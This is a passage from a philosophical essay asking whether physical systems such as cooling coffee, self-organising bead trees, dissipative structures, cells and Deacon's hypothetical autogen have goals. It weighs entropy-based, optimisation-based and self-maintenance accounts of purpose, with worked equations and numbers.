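where T₀ is the starting temperature and T_s is the temperature of the surroundings, here 28.5 °C. The measurements imply that k is about 0.034 per minute. Two such containers that started 40 degrees apart would be about 12 degrees apart after 35 minutes, and less than one degree apart after two hours. Water that cools all the way from 100 °C to 28.5 °C also loses about 600 joules per kelvin of its own entropy.

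Samengo could reply that observers ascribe purposes only when the source of order is hidden or too complicated to represent, and that in these cases the source is obviously the freezer or the cool room. This reply would exclude both cases, but it would make having a goal depend on how much the observer knows. For example, a visitor who had never seen a thermostat could correctly ascribe a goal to it, even though the engineer who built it would be right to say it has none.

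### Targets, basins and disturbances

A stricter criterion might exclude these cases without referring to what anyone knows. *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimising system as one that tends to evolve towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger "basin of attraction", despite disturbances along the way. Flint notes that this is very close to an attractor. The system must also be physically closed and include both whatever does the optimising and whatever it acts on, so in Samengo's example it would have to include the demon.

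One of Flint's examples is a computer program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, it still arrives at 1.414. Another example is a team of builders in a sealed chamber with food, materials and a plan. If someone removes a wall at night, the builders replace it. But if someone moves a billiard ball while the balls are in motion, the balls come to rest somewhere else, and a satellite nudged off course stays in its new orbit. A capped bottle keeps its water in but does not bring back a molecule placed outside, so its basin is no larger than its target, and it is not an optimising system.

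Disturbing only the coffee does not rule out the cooling cup as a system with a goal, because reheated coffee cools again. But a closed system includes the room. If the room is at 30 °C instead of 20 °C, the coffee settles near 30 °C, so 20 °C is not a target for the coffee and the room together. Water in a tray also stays liquid if the surrounding air is warm. A flat with a working thermostat, however, returns to 20 °C after changes both indoors and outdoors, within limits.

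The coffee and the room do reach a common temperature from every starting state. Flint would probably not count this as a target, because of an argument about the universe as a whole. The universe is heading for maximum entropy, but nearly all its possible configurations are close to maximum entropy, so the target is hardly smaller than the basin.

However, this argument also excludes systems that Flint accepts. A ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley is an optimising system on Flint's definition, though a weak one. A 10-gram marble that rolls down 10 centimetres and stops turns about 0.01 joules into heat, which raises the entropy of its surroundings by about 3.5 × 10¹⁸ bits. If we count every arrangement of the molecules, as we do for the universe, nearly all the configurations have the marble at the bottom. Builders also turn food into heat as they work, so the argument excludes the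 building of a house too.

These targets are small only if we count the positions of the marble and the bricks and ignore the heat. But we could equally count only the temperature difference between the coffee and the room, and then zero would be a small target too. Flint's definition removes the observer's choice of boundary, but the observer still has to choose what to count.

Flint also asks whether a system is retargetable, meaning that a microscopic change can give it a different target. A few altered memory cells could make a robot carry a vase to another place, but no such change would make a ball settle halfway up the valley. This test also excludes the coffee, and a thermostat would pass if we allowed a change as large as turning its dial. A tree is an intermediate case, since giving its leaves a new target shape would require changing the genes in all its cells. Some chemicals can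 form more than one kind of crystal, and a tiny seed can determine which kind grows throughout a solution.

### Optimisation measured in bits

Flint's definition differs from an earlier one by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, measures how improbable it is that a random outcome would be at least as good as the actual one. If all the outcomes are equally likely,

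optimisation power = log₂ (N / n)

where N is the number of possible outcomes and n is the number that rank at least as high as the actual one.

Suppose Ava ranks the 1,024 places where the ball could end up, with the basket first and the rug second. If the robot puts the ball in the basket, N/n is 1,024 and the optimisation power is 10 bits, the same as the fall in entropy. If it leaves the ball on the rug, two places rank at least as high, so the power is 9 bits. If Ava instead ranks the basket last, every place is at least as good, so the power of putting the ball there is zero, even though the ball moves in the same way and its entropy falls by the same amount as before.

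The score therefore depends on the ranking, and any outcome can get the highest score if we choose the ranking afterwards. Yudkowsky imagines flipping a coin 30 times and asks how anyone could know that no mind wanted exactly the sequence that came up. If some mind did want it, the result would represent 30 bits of optimisation.

He answers that attributing preferences to a system has to shorten our description of what happens. Listing where the ball ends up on ten occasions takes 100 bits, but saying once that the robot wants it in the basket takes only about 10. However, "the ball always ends up in the basket" is just as short and doesn't mention preferences. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about a coin that always comes up heads. He thinks talk of optimisation is worthwhile when we can disturb a system enough to make its intermediate steps unpredictable, yet can still predict its narrow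 final outcome. Whether we can depends on who is predicting. He says a sufficiently powerful mind could model a human brain as moving parts without needing to mention preferences.

We can rank a system's states without the system preferring any of them. *Order-theoretic optimization* puts the states in an order that could be called a preference ordering, but warns against assuming too much about the system. For example, freezing scores highly if we rank the states of water by how much of it is ice, and zero if we rank them by how much is liquid. The formula gives us no reason to attribute either ranking to the water. A later review of such measures, *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), also starts from a preference ordering or a utility function.

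The measure also needs the probabilities of the outcomes in the absence of optimisation. If the floor slopes so that the ball would roll into the basket half the time anyway, putting it there scores only 1 bit. In a freezer, water would turn to ice anyway, so freezing scores zero under either ranking. This is the right result, but we get it only because we treated the freezer as part of the background. If we also treated the robot as part of the background, putting the ball in the basket would score zero. To decide which processes to leave out of the background, we already have to know which ones are optimising.

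This is not a problem for Yudkowsky, who wanted to measure how powerful a mind is, given what it wants. He also uses preferences to explain how optimisation is compatible with the second law. Suppose a switch determines whether the world is saved or destroyed, and nobody knows how it is set. Forcing it into the right position removes one bit of entropy from the switch and adds at least one bit elsewhere, perhaps as a photon of waste heat. People care about the switch but not the photon, so relative to their preferences the entropy has fallen. Their preferences separate the switch from the photon, just as Samengo's observer separated the gas from the demon. But a definition of goals that relies on preferences is circular, just as one that relies on desires is.

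## Can the flow of energy and the growth of entropy explain purposeful behaviour?

Samengo looked for goals in a local fall in entropy. Other researchers have looked for them in the rise in entropy that has to accompany it elsewhere, or in the flow of energy that produces that rise. This second approach is attractive because the second law of thermodynamics already gives change a direction and can be stated without reference to minds.

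### Order that speeds up dissipation

In 1991 Rod Swenson and Michael Turvey, who studied perception and action, argued that ordered, end-directed systems arise because they dissipate energy faster than disordered ones. Dissipating energy means turning energy that could have done work into heat.

A thin layer of oil over a low flame shows what they had in mind. When the bottom is only slightly warmer than the top, heat passes through the oil as its molecules jostle each other. Above a certain temperature difference, the oil starts to circulate in regular rolls, which carry heat up much faster. The rate of entropy production is

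Σ = J (1/T_top − 1/T_bottom)

where J is the heat flow. If 10 watts pass from 310 kelvin to 300 kelvin, Σ is about 1.1 milliwatts per kelvin. If the rolls triple the heat flow between the same temperatures, they also triple Σ. The oil has become more orderly, and total entropy is growing faster.

Swenson and Turvey extended this to animals, which use perception and action to reach energy sources that would otherwise go unused. *Entropy, Ecology and Evolution* similarly claims that life, through photosynthesis and metabolism, makes the universe's entropy rise faster than it would if sunlight fell on a lifeless Earth.

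### Metal beads in oil

In *End-Directed Evolution and the Emergence of Energy-Seeking Behavior in a Complex System*, Kondepudi, Kay and Dixon (2015) describe a non-living system that seems to behave as Swenson and Turvey would expect. They put 10 to 60 chromium beads, each four millimetres across, in a dish of viscous oil. A metal ring in the oil served as one electrode, and the other hung about four centimetres above the surface. They then applied 15,000 to 30,000 volts.

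The voltage stirs the oil and polarises the beads, which makes them interact with one another. They gather into strings, and when one string touches the ring, a tree with swaying branches forms. Kondepudi and colleagues measured the current, I, and calculated the entropy production as

Σ = VI/T

where V is the voltage and T the temperature. At 26,000 volts, 50 millionths of an amp and room temperature, this is about 4.4 milliwatts per kelvin. It jumped when a tree touched the ring. Repeated trials at about the same voltage gave trees of very different shapes, but nearly the same final value of Σ.

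The trees also moved. With the upper electrode off centre, Kondepudi and colleagues held the foot of a tree with two plastic gates in a part of the ring where Σ was low. When they opened a gate, the tree moved along the ring to where Σ was higher. When they dislodged it by tilting the dish five degrees for five seconds, it went back. When they coated part of the ring with a high-resistance material, a tree moved up to the edge of the coating and then backed away. Trees that lost a branch repaired themselves, sometimes in a different shape but with Σ restored. Kondepudi and colleagues call these behaviours "energy-seeking behavior".

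The tree is plastic and persistent by Nagel's criteria, but so is a marble in a bowl, and a tree behind a gate resembles a marble that someone is holding on the slope. *Oscillatory dynamics of an electrically driven dissipative structure*, a later study of the same system, attributes the trees' formation to electrical forces in the dish, which drive the polarised beads to connect to the ring and conduct charge away. Nobody has worked out the trees' later movements in detail, because they depend on the beads, the field and the flowing oil together. Kondepudi and colleagues say that no theory explains why the current should increase.

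The experiments also don't settle what the tree is seeking. At a fixed voltage and a nearly constant temperature, Σ is proportional to the current, so a tree that moves to higher entropy production also moves to higher current and lower resistance. Kondepudi and colleagues acknowledge this, and chose entropy production because it applies to all systems out of equilibrium. But the choice matters for identifying the tree's goal. With a fixed voltage, the power is V²/R, so a fall in the resistance R raises it. If the supply fixed the current instead, the power would be I²R, and the same fall would lower both the power and the entropy production. Earlier researchers who studied similar beads had described them as evolving towards *minimum* dissipation.

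The system also doesn't always reach the state with the highest Σ. Twenty beads in a single tree produce entropy faster than the same beads in ten trees of two. Yet small trees regrouped into larger ones after the experimenters tilted the dish, and Kondepudi and colleagues conclude that the system can get stuck until something disturbs it enough. We would expect this if each bead responds only to the forces on it at the time.

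### Is maximum entropy production a law?

Swenson and Turvey's argument depends on the principle of maximum entropy production, that a system out of equilibrium tends towards the states that produce entropy fastest. The second law is much weaker, because it doesn't set how fast entropy must rise. The law allows a log to lie next to a fireplace for years, although burning it would produce a lot of entropy in an hour.

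Kondepudi, De Bari and Dixon, who use the maximum entropy production principle, say in *Dissipative Structures, Organisms and Evolution* (2020) that it is controversial and that it fails for some systems, including an ordinary resistor at a fixed voltage. If 10 volts drive 2 amps through a wire at 300 kelvin, the rate of entropy production, Σ, is 67 milliwatts per kelvin. If the current then heats the wire to 350 kelvin and this raises its resistance by a fifth, Σ falls to 48. For systems close to equilibrium, where flows are proportional to the forces that drive them, the chemist Ilya Prigogine derived the opposite principle, that the steady state has the *lowest* possible entropy production. The maximum principle does hold for many other systems, and several researchers have proposed conditions for when it applies.

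Defenders of the principle can say that a system produces entropy as fast as its constraints allow, and that a log that isn't burning is too cold to catch fire. This is reasonable if they can list the constraints in advance. But if they count anything that keeps entropy production below the maximum as a constraint, no observation could show that the principle is wrong. Defining a goal as what a system would reach "unless something interferes" has the same fault.

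If the principle were true, it would explain why orderly flows form. It would also imply that the bacterium climbing a gradient of useless sugar has failed, because its goal was a source of energy to dissipate. But every other system would have the same goal. When Ava seals a draughty window, she wants to lose less heat, and she succeeds by slowing entropy production. Even if civilisation as a whole dissipates more energy every year, that does not make dissipation the goal of her work on the window. The principle also has trouble excluding systems that have no goals, such as a small leak in an earth dam. The leak widens as the water washes soil away, which increases both the flow and the entropy production.

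### The cost of an irreversible change

The physicist Jeremy England started from a much better supported result. The microscopic laws are reversible, so any sequence of molecular events could also run backwards. In surroundings at a constant temperature T, a sequence that releases heat Q is more likely than its reverse by a factor of e^(Q/k_B T). England (2012), in *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, averages over all the microscopic ways in which a system can get from one large-scale condition, I, to another, II. The article appeared in a journal in 2013. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, gives the result in its general form:

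ΔS + Q/(k_B T) ≥ ln [ P(I → II) / P(II → I) ]

Here ΔS is the change in the system's own entropy, Q is the average heat released, and each P is the probability of the change within a fixed time. The left side is the total entropy produced, in natural units (about 1.44 bits each). If a change is 1,000 times as likely as its reversal, it must produce at least 6.9 of these units, or about 10 bits. If the system's own entropy stays constant, the minimum heat is about the same as for erasing the robot's 10-bit record.

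England's inequality itself is well supported. *Biology and nonequilibrium* (2015) rederives it without his assumption that the dynamics are random, and adds a variant that also holds for quantum systems.

England estimated the minimum heat that physics allows *E. coli* to release when it divides. A cell can divide in 20 minutes, but for this to reverse, one of the two resulting cells would have to turn back into the food that made it. He estimated how unlikely that is from the bonds that hold proteins together, each of which lasts about 600 years in water. He concluded that the bacterium releases less than three times the minimum heat.

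England also considered a self-copying RNA molecule that doubles in an hour and has a half-life of four years. From the ratio of these times, he calculated that copying must release at least 7 kilocalories of heat per mole, compared with about 10 in experiments. Kolchinsky accepts the general inequality but rejects this use of it. The inequality compares copying with its exact reverse. Because an existing molecule helps to make each copy, the reverse also needs a second molecule to help, so it can't happen at the fixed rate per molecule that England's calculation requires. If a replicator instead breaks down into other waste products, that is a separate process, and its rate sets no general limit on the heat released by copying.

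The inequality applies to any two conditions I and II, which is a bigger limitation for a definition of goals. A teacup that falls off a table is far more likely to break than the pieces are to jump back together, so breaking must produce entropy too. The inequality gives the minimum entropy that must be produced in going from I to II, whether or not II is anybody's goal. England makes a related point about self-replication. He writes that physicists can't attribute any more agency to a bacterium's atoms than to those in the sugar it eats. He calls self-replication "something that happens relative to an observer", because somebody first has to classify the arrangements of atoms, for example by asking a microbiologist how many live bacteria each one contains.

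### Dissipative adaptation

England's later hypothesis, presented in *Dissipative adaptation in driven self-assembly* (2015), concerns which structures will form when an outside source, such as light or shaking, keeps driving a large number of particles. Some arrangements absorb more energy from the source than others, as a child on a swing gains more from pushes at the right rhythm. The absorbed energy can carry the particles over a barrier that their ordinary thermal motion would rarely cross. If they then lose that energy as heat, they can't use it to cross back, so the change tends to last. As lasting changes accumulate, the particles end up in arrangements that look adapted to the source, having absorbed and dissipated an unusual amount of energy along the way.

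The mathematics compares two possible outcomes, y and z, of the same starting state x:

P(x → y) / P(x → z) = e^(−(E_y − E_z)/k_B T) × [P*(y → x) / P*(z → x)] × [⟨e^(−W/k_B T)⟩_(x→z) / ⟨e^(−W/k_B T)⟩_(x→y)]

The first factor favours outcomes with lower energy, E. The second favours outcomes from which the system can more easily return to x when the drive runs in reverse (marked by the asterisk). The third favours outcomes that the system reaches by absorbing more work, W. The angle brackets stand for an average over paths. If the first two factors are equal for y and z, and the system absorbs 5 k_B T more work on every path to y than on any path to z, then y is at least e⁵, or about 150, times as likely.

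But the first two factors are often unequal, in which case the third may not decide the outcome. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) calls dissipative adaptation "still somewhat controversial" for a related reason. A path that absorbs work is more likely than its reverse, but not necessarily more likely than a completely different path from the same starting point. England presents dissipative adaptation as a speculative hypothesis that researchers have to test in particular systems.

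Kachman, Owen and England tested this idea in a simulation in *Self-Organized Resonance during Search of a Diverse Chemical Space* (2017). Twenty particles moved along a line, and springs between them formed and broke at random. An outside force shook one of the particles at a fixed frequency. In the first version, a stretched spring was less likely to break. The networks developed a natural frequency that matched the shaking, and for a wide range of frequencies they dissipated more energy than the random networks that formed without shaking. Networks that resonate with the shaking stretch their springs more, and stretched springs last longer, so these networks last longer too.

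Kachman and colleagues then reversed the rule, so that a stretched spring was more likely to break. Networks that resonated now shook apart, and dissipation fell below the level of the random networks. England compares such outcomes to the shards of a goblet. The goblet had to absorb energy to shatter, but its shards absorb less than it did.

Kachman and colleagues count both results as dissipative adaptation, since the surviving networks in both have a history of absorbing work. This is consistent with the equation, but it makes the hypothesis less informative about how a system will change. Whether dissipation rose or fell depended on how the springs broke. Results from other models also differ. *Quantum dissipative adaptation* (2021) models a quantum system with three energy levels, in which the most adapted state was the one with a history of absorbing the most work. *A Drive towards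 Thermodynamic Efficiency for Dissipative Structures in Chemical Reaction Networks* uses simulations to argue that chemical networks may be under pressure to become more efficient.

*Statistical Physics of Adaptation* (2014) raises the question of why a structure that absorbs energy well would last. To dissipate energy reliably this way, the structure has to keep changing, and the changes might destroy the shape that absorbs the energy. A structure that copies itself would solve this problem, because each copy changes the system as a whole but preserves the useful pattern. This may explain why the most striking examples of such structures are alive.

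Dissipative adaptation plausibly explains some kinds of order, such as how a network can come to match the force that shakes it, but it gives no reason to say that the resonating network succeeded and the shattered one failed. We could call resonance the goal in the first simulation only in the sense that we could call the bottom of the bowl the marble's goal. A related simulation could be misread in the same way. *Spontaneous Fine-Tuning to Environment* (Horowitz and England, 2017) found that randomly connected chemical networks tended towards states finely tuned to the forces available in their environment, even though only rare combinations of concentrations could draw on strong forces. Chemistry World's *Does adaptation lead to a molecular Darwinism?* treats this result as a warning against reading a function into apparent fine-tuning after the fact.

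### A force that keeps options open

In 2013 Alexander Wissner-Gross and Cameron Freer proposed a link between entropy and intelligent behaviour that concerns the entropy of a system's possible futures. Their "causal entropic force" pushes a system towards states from which more futures are open to it:

F(X₀) = T_c ∇S_c(X, τ), evaluated at X = X₀

S_c(X, τ) = −k_B Σ P(path | X) ln P(path | X)

The sum covers every path the system could follow from state X during the next τ seconds (for continuous paths it becomes an integral). ∇ gives the direction in which S_c rises fastest, and T_c sets the strength of the force.

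A particle in a corridor of five squares moves one square left or right at each step and can't pass through the end walls. From the middle square it can follow four different two-step paths, from the squares next to it three, and from the end squares only two. If all the paths from a square are equally likely, the path entropies of the five squares, in order, are 1, 1.58, 2, 1.58 and 1 bits. The force therefore pushes the particle towards the middle, and in Wissner-Gross and Freer's simulation a particle in a box moved to the centre.

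They also simulated a cart with a pole hinged to it, and the force made the cart swing the pole up and keep it balanced. A small push can send an upright pole into many different movements but only makes a hanging pole sway a little, so the upright pole has more possible futures. *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014) notes that the force made a range of systems behave in apparently intelligent ways, and uses the same principle to model how animals move in groups.

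However, no known physical force works like this. A stretched rubber band pulls back because its long molecules have more crumpled arrangements than straight ones, but this entropic pull comes from the molecules' present motion and collisions. A gas molecule in a box is not drawn to the centre, and a real pole on an unpowered cart falls over. To make the simulated pole balance, a computer has to work out the possible futures and then apply the push. The designers choose how far ahead it calculates and how strong the push is.

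The formula contains no purposive terms, but it is easy to write such a formula for any goal. An engineer could program a robot to move under a force of −k(x − x_keys), where x is its position and x_keys is the position of Ava's keys. The robot would go to the keys, but the equation would not explain why the keys were its goal, because the engineer put them in the equation. Wissner-Gross and Freer put open futures in their equation in the same way. *The Computational Theory of Intelligence* (2014) describes them as starting with a global principle and working backwards, and reports a similar result from *minimising* entropy.

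If an animal or a robot really steered by its possible futures, something in it would have to represent those futures before they happened. That might explain its behaviour well, but a state that represents a possible future already has intentionality. *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* treats the principle as an assumption about our own knowledge, that we know as little as possible about which path an agent will take. This needs no new force, but the principle then helps an observer predict an agent without explaining what directs it.

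The mathematics is also disputed. Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, argues that if time passes in discrete steps and random disturbances are the same in every state, then so is the entropy of the future paths, and the force is zero. In the corridor, the force exists only because the walls limit the random steps. Without walls, a particle would have four two-step paths from every square. Kappen also argues that the definition for continuous time is incomplete.

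Even as a description of behaviour, keeping options open fits only some goals. It makes sense for someone who doesn't yet know what she will need. But a bird that sits on its eggs for a fortnight gives up most of what else it could have done, and Ava stops searching other rooms once she has found her keys. Like maximum entropy production, the principle gives every system the same goal, so it can't explain why the bird wants to be on the nest.

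### Formalisms that start with a goal or an agent

Two more recent theories connect purpose with energy in a different way, by measuring how much work goes into it. Fagan (2026), in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as the amount of goal-directed work an agent produces for each unit of information it irreversibly processes. He first calculates the agent's whole effect on its surroundings by comparing what happens with what would have happened if the agent had been passive. He then applies a "projection operator" to this effect, which keeps only the part relevant to the goal:

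W_goal = E[ π_G (W_port − ΔA_env) ]

Here W_port is the work that passes from the agent to its surroundings, ΔA_env is the change the agent causes in the surroundings' stored capacity for further change, π_G is the operator for goal G, and E is an average. Suppose a robot spends 100 joules, of which 60 go into moving a ball and 40 into stirring the air. The operator can keep the 60 joules and drop the 40 only if someone has already specified that the goal concerns the ball. With a different G, the same movements would produce a different amount of goal-directed work, so the formula takes the goal as an input. Fagan proposes to find an agent's boundary by looking for the smallest one that maximises the agent's efficiency, but efficiency depends on goal-directed work, so this search also requires the goal to be specified.

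Burgess (2025), in *On The Role of Intentionality in Knowledge Representation*, treats intent as a kind of thermodynamic work. His practical aim is to pick out the important phrases in a text without a large language model. Phrases that appear moderately often are more likely to be intended than those that appear once, which may be accidents, or constantly, which are probably padding. This is especially so if they are long, because they took more work to produce. The method may be useful for finding a book's themes.

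Burgess's account of intent doesn't work as a definition of directedness because it already assumes agents. He says that intent "always originates from an active agent source", and that a second agent assesses it through intentional processes of its own. He defines a cognitive agent as any "attentive agent" that receives input from outside, processes it and reacts. If "attentive" has its ordinary meaning, the definition also assumes a mind. Burgess uses the word much more broadly, which avoids that assumption but makes almost everything an agent. He counts even a single atom that absorbs light as a cognitive agent with respect to certain processes.

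## Do systems that maintain themselves have goals of their own?

A bacterium, unlike a rock, has to act to go on existing. It falls apart if it stops taking in food, replacing its proteins and repairing its membrane. In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde quote the philosopher Hans Jonas's 1968 remark about metabolism: "'To be' is its intrinsic goal." On this view, a system that must act to go on existing has its own existence at stake, and its goal comes from that. The goal would not depend on the system's ancestors, so Ava's chance duplicate could have a goal. Nor would it depend, as it did for Kolchinsky and Wolpert, on a scientist's choice of viability function.

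### A candle flame and a cell

*An Organizational Account of Biological Functions* (Mossio, Saborido and Moreno, 2009) turns this idea into a definition. Its central notion is organisational closure, in which a system's large-scale pattern and its small-scale processes keep each other going. In a candle flame, burning wax vapour releases heat. The heat keeps the temperature high enough for burning, vaporises more wax and makes the air rise, which draws in oxygen and carries away waste gases. The wax therefore keeps burning partly because of the effects of the burning.

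On their account, a trait T of a system S has a function if and only if

C1. T contributes to maintaining the organisation of S;

C2. the organisation of S helps to produce and maintain T; and

C3. S is organisationally differentiated, which means that it produces distinct parts that help to maintain it in different ways.

| Condition | Candle flame | Cell |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C1 | Met: burning keeps the wax hot and draws in oxygen | Met: the membrane keeps chemicals at the concentrations the cell needs |
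| C2 | Met: burning continues only because the flame keeps up the heat | Met: the cell makes and repairs its membrane |
| C3 | Not met: all the reactions produce a single pattern, the flame | Met: the membrane holds chemicals in, while DNA serves as a template for replacing proteins |

A heart meets all three conditions, because it keeps the body alive by pumping blood and the body keeps the heart alive. Oxygen also helps maintain the body, but the body does not make it, so it is useful without having a function. A heart that can't pump fails C1 and is dysfunctional.

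People can live without some functions, such as sight, but a sighted person relies on her eyes to find food and move about, and if they fail she has to maintain herself differently. Mossio and colleagues also count the heart's noise as a secondary function when it helps a doctor make a diagnosis, but pumping is the heart's primary function because even the body's most basic way of staying alive requires it.

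Mossio and colleagues require less for goals than for functions, however. A system needs only closure to have goals, and its goal states are the stable states through which it can exist. This excludes the marble, the cooling coffee and the thermostat, because none of them does anything to maintain itself. But by this definition, flames, hurricanes and the rolls in heated oil have goals, even though their parts have no functions.

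Adding C3 to the definition of a goal might exclude these cases, but it is unclear why having several distinct parts should determine whether a system has anything at stake. Critics also argue that a candle flame can meet C3, because it produces two things that help maintain it in different ways: a pool of melted wax, which feeds the wick, and a current of air, which supplies oxygen. Mossio and colleagues could reply that the pool and the current are aspects of a single pattern, but then whether a system has functions seems to depend on how finely we describe it.

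### Errors that a system can detect

A candle flame can only shrink and go out when its wax runs low, but a bacterium that is swimming away from food tumbles and tries another direction. Mark Bickhard, an American philosopher and psychologist whose work on the flame Mossio and colleagues cite, thinks this difference is important because the bacterium changes how it maintains itself when conditions change.

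To explain how an animal could detect its own errors, Bickhard proposes that a state represents something by preparing the animal for an interaction and for how that interaction will turn out. A frog's brain state, for example, prepares it to shoot out its tongue and then to receive certain signals from its mouth, which presupposes that there is something to catch. If there isn't, the signals don't come, the anticipation was false, and the frog can respond to the difference. If the state were instead about flies because such states helped the frog's ancestors to catch them, the frog couldn't detect the error, because it can't compare the state with the world or know what happened to its ancestors.

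This account can identify an error in a single case, which an average over many cases could not. But it closely resembles the definition Chisholm criticised, which treats an expectation as a bodily state that an event fulfils or disrupts. If an impostor meets Jones at the station, Jones has every sensation he was prepared for. Similarly, a frog that swallows a black disc may receive all the signals it anticipated. Bickhard could say that the frog is still wrong because eating presupposes that the object is food. But then the frog may never detect its error, and it is an error because discs don't keep frogs alive. The account would again depend on self-maintenance to supply the goal.

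### Three conditions for agency

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde published their definition of an agent in 2009. They require individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity.

Individuality means that a system sets its own boundary. A desk, a pen and a lamp make up a workplace only because somebody finds it useful to group them. If agents also needed an observer to set their boundaries, that observer would need another observer, and so on. This is much like the regress that threatened Samengo's account. Barandiaran and colleagues propose that an individual is a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other, enables at least one other, and would run down if isolated from the network.

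A cell satisfies this criterion, but so might a sealed greenhouse in which mice and plants supply each other with carbon dioxide and oxygen. Barandiaran and colleagues accept that such networks can overlap and contain one another. So even if their criterion can be used to identify boundaries without an observer, it doesn't determine which of several nested systems a given goal belongs to.

Interactional asymmetry means that the system acts on its surroundings and is not merely affected by them. Barandiaran and colleagues first consider requiring the agent to supply the energy. But a gliding bird supplies very little, which is why Rosenblueth and colleagues classed soaring as passive. They then consider statistical measures of influence, but these would hardly distinguish someone who dives off a cliff from someone who falls. Their own solution is to ask whether the agent changes the conditions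 of the interaction:

dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p belongs to Q

S is the agent's state, E is the environment's state, and Q is the set of conditions that determine how they affect each other. The first two equations treat agent and environment alike. The third introduces an asymmetry, because the agent's own state changes one of the conditions, p, during some period T. For example, a diver uses her muscles to leave the ledge, and then gravity causes most of her motion. Barandiaran and colleagues acknowledge that it may be a problem to decide what counts as changing a condition. An engineer could include the angle of a bird's wings in S, and the asymmetry might then disappear from the model.

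Normativity means that the system regulates its interactions according to a norm of its own. Someone with a Parkinson's tremor is an individual and the source of the movement, but the movement follows no such norm. When a cat warms her kitten, the kitten's temperature meets a norm set by its own body, but the cat supplies the heat. A bacterium that swims towards food meets all three conditions.

Under the full definition, an agent changes its interactions with the environment "adaptively", meaning that the change helps to maintain some of the processes that make up the agent. This uses no purposive terms, but taken literally it makes success a condition of agency. Climbing a gradient of useless sugar maintains none of a bacterium's processes, so the bacterium would not count as an agent in that interaction, but under the failure test it must count as having acted and failed. If the change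 only has to be of a kind that usually helps, the definition relies on what is usual, as Whyte's account of desire did.

### Deacon's autogen

The anthropologist Terrence Deacon doubts that flames are a good model for living things, because a flame destroys what it depends on. A flame that burns six grams of wax an hour will finish a 60-gram candle in ten hours, and if it burns faster, it will go out sooner. Hamidi and Deacon (2026) call such structures "self-eliminating" in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*.

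Deacon's alternative is the autogen, a hypothetical particle that resembles a virus but needs no host. It combines two chemical processes that would each soon stop without the other. One is a cycle in which catalysts help make each other, multiplying quickly until they use up their raw materials or drift apart. The other is the self-assembly of molecules into a closed shell, like the protein coat of a virus. This stops when too few of the molecules are nearby.

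In an autogen, the catalytic cycle also makes the shell molecules, so shells form fastest where the catalysts are most active and enclose them before they can drift apart. Once the shell closes, the catalysts inside run out of raw materials and stop working. If heat or a collision breaks the shell, the catalysts meet new raw materials outside, start working again and produce a new shell. With enough material, a broken autogen could form two new ones.

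According to Hamidi and Deacon, the relation in which each process limits the other survives this damage and repair, whichever molecules take part. They say that an autogen can succeed or fail at persisting, and that this standard of success is its own. In 2023 Deacon and the philosopher Miguel García-Valdecasas presented the autogen as a physical model of acting for an end. Its two processes develop towards a state that prevents the whole from running down. This doesn't require a future state to act on the present, or natural selection to have favoured the autogen for doing it.

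Deacon and two colleagues published a computer simulation of autogenesis in 2016, but nobody seems to have made an autogen from real molecules. Both processes an autogen needs are realistic, since virus coats assemble themselves and chemists have made molecules that catalyse each other's formation. But nobody has yet shown that a single set of chemicals can do both at suitable rates.

Even if someone made an autogen, it would be a doubtful case of agency. It does nothing while its shell is intact, and something outside usually has to break the shell. In a 2021 variant, Deacon supposed that molecules of raw material stick to the shell and weaken it, so that it tends to open where there is material for rebuilding it. A useless molecule of similar shape could then make the shell open where there is none. This looks like a mistake only if we have already accepted that the autogen's goal is to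 persist.

Hamidi and Deacon also argue that evolution cannot be the original source of such norms. They begin with reinforcement learning, in which a computer program learns to obtain as much numerical reward as possible. An engineer chooses the reward, so the program's norm comes from the engineer. An animal's rewards may come from its body's need to keep its temperature and other variables within limits, and those limits may come from evolution. But evolution requires things that already survive and reproduce. Hamidi and Deacon conclude that this chain of explanations ends only with a unit that produces and maintains itself.

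Natural selection cannot begin until something makes copies of itself, but it does not follow that the first such things had goals. Speech requires creatures that can make noises, but the noises need not mean anything before there is a language. Similarly, a defender of selected-effect functions can say that self-maintenance made selection possible and that goals appeared only with selection.

### Does persistence supply a norm?

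Mossio and colleagues say that a self-maintaining system "must" behave in certain ways, because otherwise it would cease to exist. Barandiaran's *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (2025) makes the broader claim that for agents, norms replace laws and goals replace equilibria. But a cell that dies has not broken any law of physics, and Mossio's "must" only states a condition for survival. An ice cube must also stay below 0 °C or it will melt, but we don't normally call its melting a failure.

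A cell differs physically from an ice cube because the cell's own activity keeps it in existence. But that activity also warms the cell's surroundings and uses up its food, so we still need a reason to judge the cell by whether it survives rather than by how much heat it gives off.

The best reason available to Mossio and colleagues for preferring survival to the cell's other effects is that survival helps to explain why the cell's parts are there. The cell still has a membrane partly because the membrane keeps the cell going and the cell repairs the membrane. Warming the surroundings doesn't generally explain the membrane's presence in this way. This reason does not depend on a scientist's interests, and it answers part of the objection to Kolchinsky and Wolpert's choice of viability function.

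A cell's activity helps to explain why the cell still exists, but this does not show that the cell ought to survive or that surviving is good for it. In *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory*, Barrett finds a problematic ambiguity in how value and norms enter enactive theory, which grounds the mind in the activity of living bodies. A definition of a goal may need only a standard that the system can fail to meet. But burning also helps to explain why a flame is still burning, so anyone who uses this argument to say that a dying cell has failed must either say the same of a flame that goes out or find another difference between them.

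### Offspring and hidden history

Mossio and colleagues concede that, on their definition, a hen's ovaries have no function for her, because they do not keep her alive and her chicks did not make them. The same holds for other reproductive traits. Mossio and colleagues suggest that these traits could have functions in a larger self-maintaining system, such as a lineage or an ecosystem, but say that nobody has yet worked out a theory of such systems. In *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions*, Saborido, Mossio and Moreno (2011) later proposed that a single self-maintaining organisation can extend across generations, so that ovaries help to maintain it just as hearts do.

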